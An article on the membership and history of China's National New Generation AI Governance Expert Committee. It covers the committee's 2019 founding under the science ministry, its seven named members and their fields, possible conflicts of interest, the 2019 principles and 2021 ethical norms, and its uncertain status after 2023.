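# Who sits on China's National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee

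## How the committee was set up, 2017 to March 2019

The National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee is a Chinese advisory body of university researchers and company executives. It works on AI governance, meaning the laws, ethical norms and oversight that shape how people develop and use AI. China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) created it in early 2019, with the public-policy scholar Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing as chair. In June 2019 the committee published eight principles for "responsible AI". DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy into English, named seven members alongside its translation of the principles.

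The committee signed the Chinese text of those principles, dated 17 June 2019, as 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会. It has no settled English name. New America's *Translation* (2019), DigiChina's version of the principles, uses "National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee". "National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence" appears in both Liu's (2019) *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, and Zhang's (2019) *New principles in place for future AI growth*, for the newspaper China Daily. China Economic Review's *China issues AI governance principles* has "national professional committee on next generation AI governance", and Yang's lecture slides, *Ethical A.I. in China*, use "Specialist Committee". Biographies of Xue Lan use other versions, most of them based on "National Expert Committee". These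 are all translations of the same Chinese name, and they differ mainly in how they translate 专业 (professional or specialised) and 新一代 ("new" or "next" generation).

### The 2017 plan

The phrase "new generation" comes from the New Generation AI Development Plan, which China's State Council, the national cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. The plan called for Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, with a core industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 the core industry was to pass 400 billion yuan and some Chinese technologies were to lead the world. By 2030 China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan.

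DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that the State Council also set a target for rules at each date. The council wanted the first ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas by 2020. It wanted an initial body of AI law and ethics, and the ability to assess and control the safety of AI systems, by 2025, and more comprehensive laws and norms by 2030. The governance committee began work less than two years before the first deadline.

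A chapter on supporting measures made these targets somewhat more specific. It included research on civil and criminal liability for AI, privacy and property, and ways to trace harm to those responsible, as well as a code of conduct for people who design AI products. China was also to take an active part in the global governance of AI, an aim Xue Lan later included when describing the committee's task.

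It is less clear whether the State Council also planned the committee itself. The plan's chapter on organisation provided for two new bodies, an implementation office inside MOST and an AI strategy advisory committee, and did not mention a governance committee, though Yang traces the committee to the plan. There is better evidence for a looser connection. In October 2019 Li Meng, a vice minister at MOST, listed the founding of the governance committee among the steps the ministry was taking to carry out the plan, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019), a news report on an AI conference in Beijing. Li also listed a major national research project, 15 "open innovation platforms" run by leading companies, and pilot zones in six cities. By Li's account, the committee was MOST's own way of meeting the plan's goals for governance.

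### MOST and the Promotion Office

MOST took the lead because it had run China's earlier state research programmes. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, an analysis of the plan's first months, point to the 863 Program for applied research and the 973 Program for basic research, both of which had produced some of the technology underlying AI. They describe MOST as a relatively small ministry that oversaw few companies and industry bodies. Its influence came from controlling most of the central government's research funding.

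Other agencies held powers that MOST lacked. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, had a large say in high-technology investment. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ran industrial policy. Triolo and Goodrich expected the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to concentrate on law, regulation and standards for AI and data. An expert committee under MOST had the backing of the main research funder, but other agencies held much of the power to regulate AI.

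The government created the New Generation AI Development Plan Promotion Office, which the 2017 plan calls an implementation office, to coordinate the ministries' work on the plan, including the large research projects, and to deal with the big private technology companies. MOST leads it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts 15 ministries and commissions in the office and dates its founding to a meeting that MOST held on 15 November 2017. Triolo and Goodrich give September 2017 and count 15 agencies besides MOST, which would make 16, but their table of policy events dates the office's announcement to November. A decision in September and a public launch in November would fit both accounts. Triolo and Goodrich also report that three organisations of the People's Liberation Army sat in the office.

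The November meeting was mainly about industry. MOST named Baidu to host a national platform for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and the speech-recognition company iFlytek for voice technology. According to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, a notice from a trade association for American technology companies in China, the ministry's leaders also called for work on the risks of AI to employment, ethics and privacy. MOST set up a body for that work more than a year later.

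### The strategic advisory committee

At the same November meeting, Wang Zhigang, who became minister of science and technology in March 2018, announced the New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee (新一代人工智能战略咨询委员会). It is easy to confuse with the governance committee because both answer to MOST, have "new generation" in their names, and include Xue Lan as a member.

The strategic advisory committee has 27 members. By CSET's count, 17 are academicians, elected members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which is the highest scientific rank in China. They include the committee's head, Pan Yunhe, a specialist in computer-aided design and advanced manufacturing. Three other members are researchers (Xu Bo, Li Bin and Zhao Chunjiang) and two are professors (Liu Zhong and Xue Lan). The remaining five come from industry: Min Wanli of Alibaba, Wang Haifeng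 of Baidu, Yao Xing of Tencent, Hu Yu of iFlytek and Yu Kai of the chip company Horizon Robotics. Four of these companies were the ones MOST had chosen to host the national platforms.

Triolo and Goodrich list each member's field. Most are branches of computing and engineering, such as software, machine vision, robotics, speech recognition and semiconductors. The list also includes an immunologist, a city planner and a specialist in intelligent agriculture. Liu Zhong works at the National University of Defense Technology, and other members specialise in defence electronics and in technology shared by civilians and the military. No member's listed field is law or ethics. Xue Lan, whose entry reads "Technology Globalization, Innovation", is the only member listed for the study of how societies manage technology in general.

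That make-up suits the committee's purpose. Wang said it would advise on "major deployments" in AI development. Min Wanli told a Chinese business newspaper in November 2017 that its job was to give the government professional, strategic guidance, especially on the AI industry. Some members also had access to the top leadership. On 31 October 2018, Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior decision-making body. Gao Wen of Peking University gave the lecture. DigiChina's *Translation* of Xi's remarks identifies him as a member of the strategic advisory committee.

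The governance committee is much smaller and deals with a different subject. Of the seven members New America names, only Xue Lan is also among the 27 on the strategic advisory committee. When a biography mentions a MOST "new generation AI" committee, readers can tell which one it was from the Chinese name, which contains 治理 (governance) for the governance committee and 战略咨询 (strategic advisory) for the strategic advisory committee.

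### February and March 2019

Published accounts differ on whether the governance committee was founded in February or March 2019. Liu, reporting for CGTN, gives February, while New America gives March, citing Xue Lan. According to Yang, Xue Lan became head of the committee on 15 February and the committee first met on 26 March. None of the three cites a founding notice from the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST).

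Some independent evidence supports the February date. CSET, citing MOST's website, reports that the Promotion Office held its annual work conference on 15 February 2019, the same day Yang gives for Xue Lan's appointment. The whole strategic advisory committee attended, so Xue Lan, as one of its 27 members, would have been there. MOST probably announced the new committee and its chair at the conference, in front of the ministries that would receive its advice, although CSET's summary does not mention an appointment.

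If so, February, the month CGTN gives, would be when the committee was announced, and March, the month DigiChina took from Xue Lan, would be when it met and started work. MOST may have named all the members on 15 February, or it may have named only the chair then and filled the other seats in the 39 days before the meeting.

On 8 March 2019, during the yearly session of China's parliament, Wang Zhigang told reporters that AI had left the laboratory and entered society, and that it was developing faster than law, ethics and public governance. He promised research towards new laws and more cooperation with other countries on the ethical and social questions. China Daily (2019) reported these remarks without mentioning a governance committee, so they show the ministry's thinking at the time but don't help date the committee's founding.

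Yang lists eight people from universities and companies for the meeting of 26 March, along with Li Meng for the ministry. Those listed were not necessarily committee members. New America counts one of the eight, the investor and AI scientist Kai-Fu Lee, among the "outside stakeholders", and he reportedly sent the meeting written recommendations.

Xue Lan said the committee had two tasks, researching policy recommendations for AI governance and identifying areas for international cooperation. The journalist Liu wrote that the government created the committee to address the legal and ethical issues around AI, and the journalist Zhang wrote that its experts examine AI's effects on law, ethics and society. Liu also called it "the AI branch of the Chinese government", which overstates its standing. None of these descriptions includes a power to issue binding rules or enforce anything, and the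 ministries sit in a separate body, the Promotion Office.

How MOST chose the members is unknown. New America gives their names and employers but not who nominated them, what criteria the ministry applied or how long they would serve, and Liu, Zhang and Yang don't cover these points in their accounts either. There is also no published rule on how a member leaves or how MOST fills an empty seat. A list from 2019 is therefore weak evidence of who sat on the committee in later years.

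### Xue Lan

The choice of chair is easier to understand, because Xue Lan's career is well documented. He was born in Beijing in 1959 and went to the State University of New York at Stony Brook in 1985 to study technology management and public administration, according to *薛瀾*, an entry in the Chinese online encyclopedia Baidu Baike. He received his doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University as an assistant professor, and joined Tsinghua in 1996. He helped run Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management from 2000 and was its dean from 2008 to 2018. In September 2018, five months before his appointment to the governance committee, he became dean of Schwarzman College, which offers an international master's programme at Tsinghua. His official Schwarzman College biography, *薛 澜*, lists his research fields as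 public policy and management, science and innovation policy, crisis management and global governance.

He came to the post as a specialist in how governments handle new technology and its risks, rather than as a builder of AI systems. He already knew the ministry's AI programme through the strategic advisory committee. His long-standing ties abroad, including an adjunct professorship at Carnegie Mellon and a non-resident fellowship at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, were useful to a committee charged with finding areas for international cooperation. Fudan University's biography *Xue Lan* (July 2026) still lists him as the committee's director.

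## The members named in 2019 and their fields

The governance committee signed its June 2019 principles only with its collective name. The members' names come from New America's introduction to its English translation, which lists seven people and their employers without citing a source. The introduction gives a post only for Xue Lan and does not state anyone's field. A copy of the translation on Stanford University's website omits the introduction, and so the members' names.

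The table below lists the other members' posts, where known, and each member's main field. Some of the source biographies are undated or later than 2019, so a few titles may differ slightly from those the members held then.

| Member | Employer | Post | Main field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan (薛澜), chair | Tsinghua University | Dean of Schwarzman College | Public policy |
| Li Renhan (李仁涵) | Shanghai University | Unknown | Uncertain, possibly law or technical standards |
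| Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) | Peking University | Professor | Video coding and machine vision |
| Gao Qiqi (高奇琦) | East China University of Political Science and Law | Director of the Institute of Political Science | Political science |
| Zeng Yi (曾毅) | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Professor at the Institute of Automation (CASIA) | Brain-inspired AI and AI ethics |
| Zhou Bowen (周伯文) | JD.com | Executive in charge of AI research | Language processing |
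| Yin Qi (印奇) | Megvii | Co-founder and chief executive | Facial recognition |

Huang Tiejun is a computer scientist who studies how machines compress and interpret images. Zhou Bowen researched language processing at IBM before joining the online retailer JD.com. Yin Qi co-founded Megvii, one of China's best-known facial recognition companies.

Zeng Yi works on AI systems modelled on the brain, but was at least as well known for his work on ethics. In *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests*, a study for the German think tank MERICS, Arcesati (2021) credits him with leading the work on the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles. These take the idea of harmony from Chinese philosophy and call for a symbiosis between humans and machines that benefits both. Zeng also led an ethics research centre at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which MOST and the Beijing city government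 support. The academy released the Beijing AI Principles on 28 May 2019, less than three weeks before the governance committee released its document.

Gao Qiqi studies how states govern. He planned two indices, the National Governance Index and the State Participation Index in Global Governance, and directed an institute at his university that works on AI and big data. Li Renhan is the least documented of the seven, with little on record about his career except that Yang names him as the author of *A.I. and International Standards*.

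Biographies of three members support the list. Xue Lan's and Gao Qiqi's mention a seat on the governance committee, and BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, a page from Zeng Yi's laboratory, dates his membership from 2019. The main evidence for the other four is New America's list and Yang's slides, which name the same seven people.

### Seven members or eight

An undated author biography of Gao Qiqi on the website of the Dutch bookseller Donner describes him as "one of the eight members" of the committee. This is good evidence that the committee had eight members at some point, because authors usually supply such biographies themselves and a member would know the committee's size. The biography places Gao at East China University of Political Science and Law. He has since moved to Fudan University in Shanghai, so the figure probably describes the committee before his move.

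Kai-Fu Lee is the most obvious candidate for the eighth seat. He is a computer scientist who ran Google's business in China before he founded the investment firm Sinovation Ventures in 2009. Yang lists eight people from universities and companies for the first meeting on 26 March 2019, and they are Lee and the seven members New America names.

New America describes Lee as an outsider who sent written recommendations, while Yang says he attended. Both accounts may draw on the same Chinese report, since they name the five academics in the same order, which is neither alphabetical nor by university. If that report said that seven people came and Lee sent written comments, it would explain New America's list of seven, and also Yang's list of eight if Yang counted written comments as taking part. Even then, Lee could have been either a member who could not attend or an invited outsider.

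Lee's biographies do not support his membership. The Chinese text of *李开复(Kai-fu Lee)*, a profile from the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin, lists his fellowship of an engineering society, his magazine honours and his role as co-chair of the World Economic Forum's AI council, but does not mention the governance committee. The Forum's council is a separate body, which Sinovation Ventures' *World Economic Forum Establishes "A.I. Council"* announced in January 2019, shortly before MOST set up the governance committee. Someone who remembered that Lee had joined an AI governance body early that year could easily confuse the two.

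The missing entry is only weak evidence against Lee. Xue, Gao and Zeng all list the committee among their posts, but an investor has less reason than a professor to list government advisory work, and Lee might have served only briefly. His movements don't help much either. The China Development Research Foundation's *Kai-Fu Lee* shows that he was a delegate to a forum in Beijing on 23–25 March 2019, so he could well have been in the city the day before the committee met, but Yang does not say where the meeting took place.

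Lee is only a possible eighth member, because there are other explanations for the count of eight. Li Meng, the vice minister at the March meeting, may have had a seat, although Yang lists him separately under "Government". Or MOST may have added someone after June 2019. Arcesati still counted seven members in June 2021. That would be evidence against a later addition if the figure came from a fresh check, but it may just repeat the 2019 list.

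### Whether the committee had a lawyer

The committee was to advise on legal as well as ethical questions, and MOST seems to have appointed two lawyers to it. Yang's slides label both Gao Qiqi and Li Renhan "law".

These labels are not very reliable. Yang gives Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy, the same "tech" label as the computer scientist Huang Tiejun, perhaps because Xue's doctorate is in engineering and public policy. Yang may also have taken Gao's label from the name of his university, which includes the word "law".

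Gao's field appears to be political science. He directed his university's institute of political science, and Fudan University's *Qiqi Gao* lists him in its school of international relations and public affairs, with international politics as his discipline. He also has links to law. Donner's biography lists him as a vice chairman of a committee on cybersecurity strategy and law at the China Communications Society, and his projects at Fudan include one on the rule of law and the modernisation of state governance. A political scientist can do this work without legal training, and neither biography mentions a law degree or a post teaching law.

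Li Renhan is harder to place because the sources disagree about his employer. New America lists him at Shanghai University, while Yang lists him at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a different institution, and connects him with its Center for AI Governance and Law. One of them may be wrong, or Li could have worked at Shanghai University while holding a second post at the law centre. He could also have changed jobs, since Yang's slides cover events up to November 2022, more than three years after New America's list.

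A post at that centre would be the best evidence that the committee had a legal member, but it would not show that Li was a lawyer. A centre for AI governance and law can also employ people who work on policy or engineering standards, and the only title Yang gives for Li concerns standards. None of these accounts describes Li's training, which would show whether he was a lawyer.

So Gao was probably not the committee's lawyer, and Li may have been. If Li was not, the committee had no legal specialist among its seven known members. It could still have taken outside legal advice. Zhang reports that the committee held "rounds of consultation" and received public suggestions before publishing the principles, but does not name anyone it consulted.

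### Employers and disciplines

Four of the seven members worked at universities, one at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two at companies. Zhang describes the members as AI and public policy experts from universities and research institutions, which fits all but the two company members, Zhou Bowen and Yin Qi.

Companies had a larger share of the seats on the governance committee than on the strategic advisory committee, where CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* counts five industry representatives among 27 members. This is true no matter who held an eighth seat.

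| Committee | Members from companies | All members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance committee, seven named members | 2 | 7 | 29% |
| Governance committee, if Lee was the eighth | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| Governance committee, if the eighth was not from a company | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| Strategic advisory committee | 5 | 27 | 19% |

The committee is so small that one appointment changes the percentages a lot. If MOST had given one of the two company seats to another professor, companies' share would have been one in seven (14%), lower than on the strategic advisory committee. The percentages are therefore poor evidence that the ministry set out to give companies more influence over governance than over development.

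The June 2019 list includes no one from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent or iFlytek, which hosted the first national AI platforms and had seats on the strategic advisory committee. MOST may have wanted to hear from other companies, or it may have wanted particular people. Of the seven employers, five have their headquarters in Beijing and two in Shanghai.

Four of the seven members came from computing (Huang, Zeng, Zhou and Yin) and two were social scientists (Xue and Gao). Li's field is uncertain. The committee's makeup was still a clear change from that of the strategic advisory committee, where scientists and engineers held nearly every seat.

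The governance committee also had a smaller share of academicians than the strategic advisory committee, where they held 17 of the 27 seats (63%). Xue Lan was not an academician. Gao's biography does not mention the title, and the two academies elect natural scientists and engineers, so they would be unlikely to choose a political scientist. Zeng was probably not an academician in 2019 either, because members normally keep the title for life and SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a biography for an AI conference in Singapore, calls him only a professor.

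Neither New America nor Yang lists any of the remaining four members, Li, Huang, Zhou and Yin, with the title. Even if all four had held it, the share would have been four in seven, or 57%, below 63%. The true number was probably much lower and may have been zero. MOST evidently did not treat scientific rank as the main qualification for advising on governance.

None of the seven was mainly a philosopher, though Zeng names philosophy among his research interests. BrainCog's *Yi Zeng* lists a professorship in a school of humanities as well as his post at CASIA. Both pages describe his position after 2019, but his work on harmony shows an earlier interest in philosophy. China had people who could have served on the committee as philosophers. Arcesati describes Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences as one of the country's leading thinkers on the philosophy and ethics of AI, and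 Duan argued for public participation in decisions about ethics.

Nobody on the list worked for a consumer association, a trade union, a patients' group or any other organisation that represents people affected by AI. Gao held posts in several associations, including one for the social uses of big data in Shanghai, but those described in his biography are professional and scholarly bodies, not campaigning groups. Five members worked for state institutions (four universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences), and the other two worked for companies that sold or used AI.

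This mattered because many people had their own objections. Arcesati cites a 2019 survey in which more than 70% of respondents worried that facial recognition would violate their privacy. That year, a visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for introducing facial recognition at its entrance, and later won. The committee included a member from a company that made such systems, but no one from a group representing the people they identify.

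### The two company seats

Including companies made practical sense because they build AI systems and see them fail in use, so they can often identify harms before a regulator does. Arcesati notes that much of the companies' research on protecting privacy in machine learning, and on defending systems against deliberately misleading inputs, came before the government took a close interest in AI ethics. Officials also expected companies to do much of the regulating themselves. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, called them the main bodies responsible for AI governance in the near term. An adviser from a company could tell the committee which rules engineers could follow.

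Yin Qi made a similar argument at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2020. According to Xinmin Weekly (2020), he said that Megvii had been the first company in the world to use facial recognition in finance, about five years earlier, when there were no industry standards or laws to guide it, so it had to develop the technology and work out how to govern it at the same time. He named rights over people's images as one of the most important open problems, because it affected contracts and legal disputes as well as products. He called conflicts between AI and the law "time bombs" that could destroy a company if it did not remove them early.

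His account also shows Megvii's stake in AI governance. Clear rules on facial images would lower its legal risk, but strict ones could limit what it sold. Yin argued that data had become the most important part of AI, that no single company or industry had enough of it, and that the state should help set standards for pricing and exchanging it. Megvii had a direct interest in how easily it could obtain data because it needed data from others.

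The conflict was sharper over police surveillance. According to Arcesati, Megvii became a technical support unit for a public security video laboratory in Xinjiang in 2017. In April 2019, the month after the committee first met, the New York Times reported that Megvii was involved in developing software to recognise ethnic minorities. In May, Human Rights Watch reported finding the company's Face++ software in an app that police used for mass surveillance of Uighurs, but later clarified that Megvii did not appear to have actively worked on the app. Megvii said in July that it could not stop others from misusing its technology. In October, the United States put the company on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations.

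Two of these reports, both about the company Yin ran, appeared while the committee was preparing its principles. He was therefore advising the government on limits to a technology that his company supplied to public security agencies. This does not show that he weakened the text, and no account describes what any member argued for. Arcesati points out more broadly that the Chinese state was often a major customer of AI companies as well as their regulator and supporter, which gave them strong reasons not to oppose its uses of AI. Academics at state institutions may have felt some of the same pressure, so replacing the two executives with professors would not necessarily have produced a more critical committee.

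JD.com's stake was more ordinary. As an online retailer, it holds records of what its customers look at and buy, so rules on consent and personal data affect it directly. The June 2019 principles also warned against "data and platform monopolies". This could have led to limits on JD.com, but it could also have helped the company against its larger rival, Alibaba.

None of the published accounts of the committee mentions a rule that members must declare their interests or withdraw from discussions that affect their employers. Megvii set up its own ethics committee in July 2019, made up of executives and outside experts, and Yin said it was the first of its kind at a Chinese AI company. Arcesati found it unclear whether that committee had changed anything, and one of the international experts Megvii listed as a member said he had never joined.

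## The members and the public record since June 2019

The committee published its principles on 17 June 2019, less than twelve weeks after its first meeting. Drafting them was its main job for the year, according to the Chinese announcement that accompanied the text. The announcement also says that MOST's Promotion Office set up the committee, which makes it more likely that the committee was launched at the office's conference on 15 February. The text does not name any members, but several members spoke to the press about it.

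### Who spoke for the principles

Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Li Renhan all spoke to reporters in June 2019. Zhang Xu, deputy director of MOST's strategic planning department, spoke for the ministry. According to Technology Times, a Pakistani news site, Zhang said the principles had gone through online suggestions, expert reviews and wider consultation, while Xue and Zeng explained the content of the principles. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) reposted a television transcript with captions listing Xue as director and Zeng as a committee member.

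These reports are most useful for Li, whose career is poorly documented. Liu calls him a professor at Shanghai University and a committee member, and Zhang (2019), in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, also calls him a member. Together with New America's list, the two reports are good evidence that he was on the committee. Liu's report also suggests that Li worked at Shanghai University in 2019, as New America says, rather than at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where Yang places him.

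Li's comments do not show whether he was a lawyer, because an engineer or a policy researcher could also have made them. He credited China's progress in AI to its data, its many uses for the technology, its research output and government support. He also wanted AI experts to work with legislators and entrepreneurs on timely rules that left "room for exploration and growth".

A year later, in *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*, Dou (2020) quoted Gao Qiqi as a member. Gao was still at East China University of Political Science and Law, so the biography that counts eight members could date from 2020 or later. In these reports, journalists identified four of the seven as members, all academics (Xue, Zeng, Li and Gao), but did not mention Huang Tiejun or the two company executives, Zhou Bowen and Yin Qi.

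Xue criticised companies in public. He told Dou that more of them had adopted internal policies based on the principles, but that they should collect less user data and protect it better. He did not single out JD.com or Megvii, though the advice applied equally to them.

The principles also contain two ideas close to Zeng's work. The first principle calls for "human-machine harmony", the theme of his Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles. The eighth calls for research into the risks of increasingly advanced AI, a long-term focus that Zeng pointed out to the press. There is no public record of who drafted which part. Zeng may have argued for both passages, though harmony is also a common theme in Chinese official language.

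### The Ethical Norms of 2021

On 25 September 2021 the committee published its second document, the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence. CSET's English translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), has six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones for managing, developing, supplying and using AI. The committee again used only its collective name, as did MOST's notice introducing the norms, dated the following day.

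Xue again spoke for the committee. In an interview on Schwarzman College's website, he said the committee released the norms at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, because they would reach a large audience there. He expected the norms to give companies clearer rules and government departments a standard to work from. Zeng's research centre at CASIA, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, posted the news in English under the title *The Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, China*. Xue and Zeng were therefore the committee's most visible members in both years.

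AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies the norms as applying mainly to the private sector. Zhou was still at JD.com when the norms came out, and Yin still ran Megvii. If both men were still on the committee, it was setting norms for their own companies. Whether either of them worked on the text is unknown.

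### Zeng Yi's other posts

Before the committee published its own principles, Zeng led the team behind the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) dates their release to Saturday 25 May, three days earlier than New America does. The institutions that released them included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Peking University, Tsinghua University, CASIA and an industry league with Baidu among its members. Three of the seven committee members worked at these institutions: Huang at Peking University, Xue at Tsinghua and Zeng at CASIA.

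Zeng founded the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance at CASIA. BrainCog's list of his advisory posts has 20 entries, and the table shows those closest to the committee's work. A dash after a year means the page gives no end date.

| Body | Zeng's role | Dates given |
|---|---|---|
| Governance committee, MOST | Member | 2019– |
| World Health Organization (WHO) group on AI in health | Expert | 2019– |
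| UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group on AI ethics | Expert | 2020– |
| AI committee of China's National Committee on Science and Technology Ethics | Board member | 2020– |
| Governance committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, China | Deputy chair | 2021– |
| UNESCO group on carrying out its AI ethics recommendation | Expert | 2022– |
| United Nations advisory body on AI | Member | None |
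| AI committee of the World Internet Conference | Co-chair | 2024– |

The international posts fit the committee's task of finding areas where China could cooperate with other countries. In June 2019 Zeng told the journalist Zhang that the world needed a joint mechanism for governing AI and that China should take part in the discussion. He joined the WHO group that year, the UNESCO group in 2020 and the UN advisory body in October 2023.

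His posts in China overlap even more directly with the committee's work. The national ethics committee deals with many of the same issues as the 2021 norms, and the industry alliance addresses those issues from the companies' side. Zeng had been an invited expert at a MOST research centre on AI development since 2018, so the ministry knew him before it chose the committee's members. This may help explain his appointment.

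More recently his work has moved towards the safety of very advanced AI. *Professor Yi Zeng*, a biography from the British research programme Responsible AI UK, lists him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and as director of a Beijing laboratory for "Safe AI and Superalignment". Superalignment is research on keeping AI systems that are more capable than people in line with human intentions.

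He has also gained a larger platform at the World Internet Conference, an international organisation that holds an annual summit in Wuzhen, China. China Daily (2024) reports that the organisation's AI committee, with more than 170 members, first met on 20 November 2024 to work on standards, safety, governance and industry. The World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) names Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as leaders of its safety programme.

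Zeng holds so many posts on the same subject that his public work is poor evidence of what the MOST committee is doing. He could give a speech on AI ethics in his role at CASIA, the Beijing institute or any of several committees. His seat on the MOST committee is better documented. BrainCog calls him a "member", while Responsible AI UK and SCAI, the Singapore conference, call him a "board member". This is probably a difference in translation, because nothing else suggests that the committee has a separate board.

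### The other members' careers

The next table gives each member's latest known posts and the latest dated evidence of a committee seat.

| Member | Latest known posts | Latest dated evidence of a seat |
|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College and of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Biography, July 2026 |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at CASIA; dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Biography, April 2025 |
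| Gao Qiqi | Fudan University | News report, June 2020 |
| Li Renhan | Uncertain | News reports, June 2019 |
| Huang Tiejun | Peking University | New America's list, June 2019 |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of Shanghai AI Laboratory; chair professor at Tsinghua; founder of Frontis.ai | New America's list, June 2019 |
| Yin Qi | Chairman of StepFun, Megvii and Qianli Technology | New America's list, June 2019 |

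Zhou made the clearest move out of a company. Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou* lists him at JD.com from September 2017 to November 2021. He was a senior vice president, ran its cloud and AI business and founded its AI research institute. He founded the company Frontis.ai in December 2021 and became director and chief scientist of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, in April 2024. TsinghuaC3I's *Bowen Zhou*, a profile from his research group with figures from August 2026, still lists him as the founder of Frontis.ai and includes AI safety and alignment among his research subjects.

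Yin became chairman of two other companies while remaining at Megvii. Sun (2024), in *Megvii Technology CEO Yin Qi Appointed Chairman of Lifan Technology*, reports that he became chairman of Lifan, a Chongqing company later renamed Qianli Technology, while still Megvii's chief executive. Gasgoo's *Personnel Changes* reports that StepFun, a large language model start-up, made him chairman on 26 January 2026. According to Tech Buzz China's *YIN Qi (印奇)* (2026), he was chairman of all three companies in June 2026. Qianli Technology also names him as an authorised representative in a document for its Hong Kong listing.

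Huang has had a leading role at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but its dates are uncertain. He also co-wrote *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (2020), which lists him at Peking University. The journal received the paper in September 2019, three months after the committee published its principles, so by then he was also researching the committee's subject.

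In 2019, two of the seven members worked for companies. If the same seven people still sit on the committee, these moves could have reduced that number to one, because only Yin now works mainly in business. The number is still two if Frontis.ai counts as Zhou's employer.

The two men's interests have also shifted, from online retail and facial recognition in 2019 to large language models, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and StepFun both develop. If Zhou and Yin still have their seats, the committee includes the heads of two organisations that build the kind of AI many new rules cover.

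One or both may also have left. If MOST chose Zhou as an individual expert, he could have kept his seat when he changed jobs. If it gave the seat to JD.com, it would have had a reason to replace him in 2021. There is no known announcement of anyone leaving or joining the committee.

### How public the membership has been

MOST was more open about its other AI committee, the strategic advisory committee it set up in 2017. The ministry reported the founding on its website and, as CSET shows, all 27 members' names became public. For the governance committee, the only known full list from the time was published by New America, which cites no source.

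Zhang's two articles for China Daily left out the company members, so newspaper readers could easily have missed them. Zhang may have based the description on the three members who spoke in June 2019, who were all academics, so there is no need to suspect that the ministry hid the executives.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology took a different approach with a similar committee, which it set up in December 2024 to develop AI standards for model evaluation, datasets, language models and risk management. TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024) gives the committee's size as 41 and identifies members by name and job, including Ma Yanjun of Baidu, Judy Zhu Hongru of Alibaba's cloud unit, Jiang Jie of Tencent and You Fang of Huawei. Feng's *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent execs among Big Tech members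 on new China AI* led with these companies' involvement.

A standards committee needs companies to apply its standards, so the ministry and the companies both gain from making their participation public, while an advisory committee can work without public attention. Readers need the names of both committees' members to spot conflicts of interest. Huawei's role in setting the standards is easy to see, but a reader in 2019 had to find New America's list or a similar Chinese report to learn that Megvii had a seat on the governance committee.

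### The committee since the 2023 reorganisation

In March 2023 the Communist Party and the State Council reorganised MOST. They created a party body above it, the Central Science and Technology Commission, and moved some of the ministry's work elsewhere. The industry ministry, for example, took over policy on developing high technology. The reform plan put the national science and technology ethics committee under the new commission but did not mention the AI governance committee.

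There is no known public record of a meeting, new member list or change of status since the reorganisation, so it is unclear whether the committee carried on as before, moved to another body or stopped meeting. The last document known to have been issued in its name is the Ethical Norms of September 2021.

The long gap in public reports is only weak evidence that the committee has been inactive. The strategic advisory committee was larger and had a published membership, yet CSET found Chinese media reports of only one event that the whole committee attended after its founding meeting. Chinese advisory committees can evidently meet, or advise ministries in writing, without much press coverage.

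The best evidence that the governance committee still exists is Xue's Fudan University biography, dated 16 July 2026, which lists him as its director. Undated biographies, including the Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Lan Xue*, also give him that title. Zeng's biography from April 2025, two years after the reorganisation, also mentions the committee. If MOST had formally closed the committee in 2023, at least one of these pages would probably no longer mention it.

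But biographies often keep a title after the work has ended. Organisations copy them from older versions, and few people have a reason to check whether a committee still meets. Zeng's own pages are an example. In November 2021, UNESCO's members adopted the recommendation its Ad Hoc Expert Group had drafted, yet BrainCog gives no end date for his place in the group. The UN advisory body published its final report in September 2024, and SCAI still described him as one of the body's experts seven months later.

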